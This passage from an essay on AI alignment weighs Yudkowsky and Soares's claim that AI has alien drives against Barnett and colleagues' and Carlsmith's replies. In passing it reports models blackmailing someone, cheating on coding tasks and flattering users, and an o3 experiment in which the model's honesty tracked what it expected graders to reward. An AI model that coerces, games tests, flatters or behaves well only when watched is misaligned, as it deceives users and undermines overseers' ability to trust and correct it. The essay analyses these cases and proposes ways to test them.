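They also discuss the misbehavior that Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence of "alien drives." One model blackmailed someone, another cheated on coding tasks, another flattered its users, and another called itself "MechaHitler." They don't find any of this alien, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. They think these examples support a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones.

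The research on emergent misalignment supports Barnett and colleagues on this point, but that isn't entirely reassuring. One reader of the essay replied that a human who became superintelligent might well be a disaster too, since people have selfish preferences that others don't share. Barnett and colleagues answer only part of this objection. They say that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. Someone who would accept neither can agree that AI is human-like and still be worried.

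Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behavior is weak evidence because developers trained the models until they behaved that way. As with the red barn, many goals could produce that behavior, and Yudkowsky and Soares think most of those goals would turn out badly if a powerful AI pursued them hard.

Barnett and colleagues answer the counting argument with an analogy. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and perhaps most possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous. We still eat them, because a poisoning plot is implausible without specific evidence.

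The comparison works against anyone who relies only on a count. But we trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, and few of them are poisoners. To trust an AI in the same way, we would need to know that it has inherited something like an ordinary person's motives, which is the question at issue. The coworker also hasn't been trained thousands of times to bring cookies. In the o3 experiment, the model's honesty did depend largely on what it predicted would score well, so the suspicion has some basis. An ordinary measurement showed this in a model far too weak to take over the world, which suggests that at least some claims about hidden motives are easier to test than either side's rhetoric implies.

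Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often treat a shocking incident as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the absence of incidents as a sign that it is easy. He is right that both count as evidence, though they needn't count equally. Suppose a certain kind of incident has a 30 percent chance of happening each year under one theory and a 10 percent chance under its rival. An incident then triples the odds in favor of the first theory, while a year without one multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. It would take more than four incident-free years to cancel out one incident.

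As of late 2025, he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly strange goal. Misbehaving models were mostly trying to finish a task, act on a goal in their instructions, be helpful or harmless, or play a recognizable character. He still suspects that we would find their motives quite alien if we understood them better, and he finds some of their written reasoning creepy. But he adds that if strange drives produce today's fairly good behavior in new situations, they might do so in more capable systems too, although their strangeness makes it harder to predict what they will lead to in a given case.

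Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive gap is between the time before AI can defeat us and the time after. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap," they write, and they have to work after it on the first try. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp gap. Microsoft's opponents can't easily shut it down, but it can't conquer the world either. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to spend a long time in the same position, while people find and fix its faults. They think this process made OpenAI's models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

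They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could shape our motives only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and none of what a person learns. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, which they think makes it more like a child's upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too.

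Finer control does make it easier to train a model to do the right thing in the cases that developers grade, but they still don't learn *why* the model does it. The late copy of o3 came from this sort of direct adjustment. Gradual progress gives people time to fix faults, but only the ones they can see, and a model that behaves well because it expects to be graded may show its faults only when it expects no grading.

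Researchers could test this disagreement by repeating the o3 experiment on each new generation of models, both before and after safety training. If training made models act less on the grader's wishes and more on their users', and this lasted as models grew more capable, Barnett and colleagues would have much better evidence than polite conversations. If safety training only taught models what graders reward, they would still be polite in conversation but would continue to act more on the grader's wishes than on their users'.
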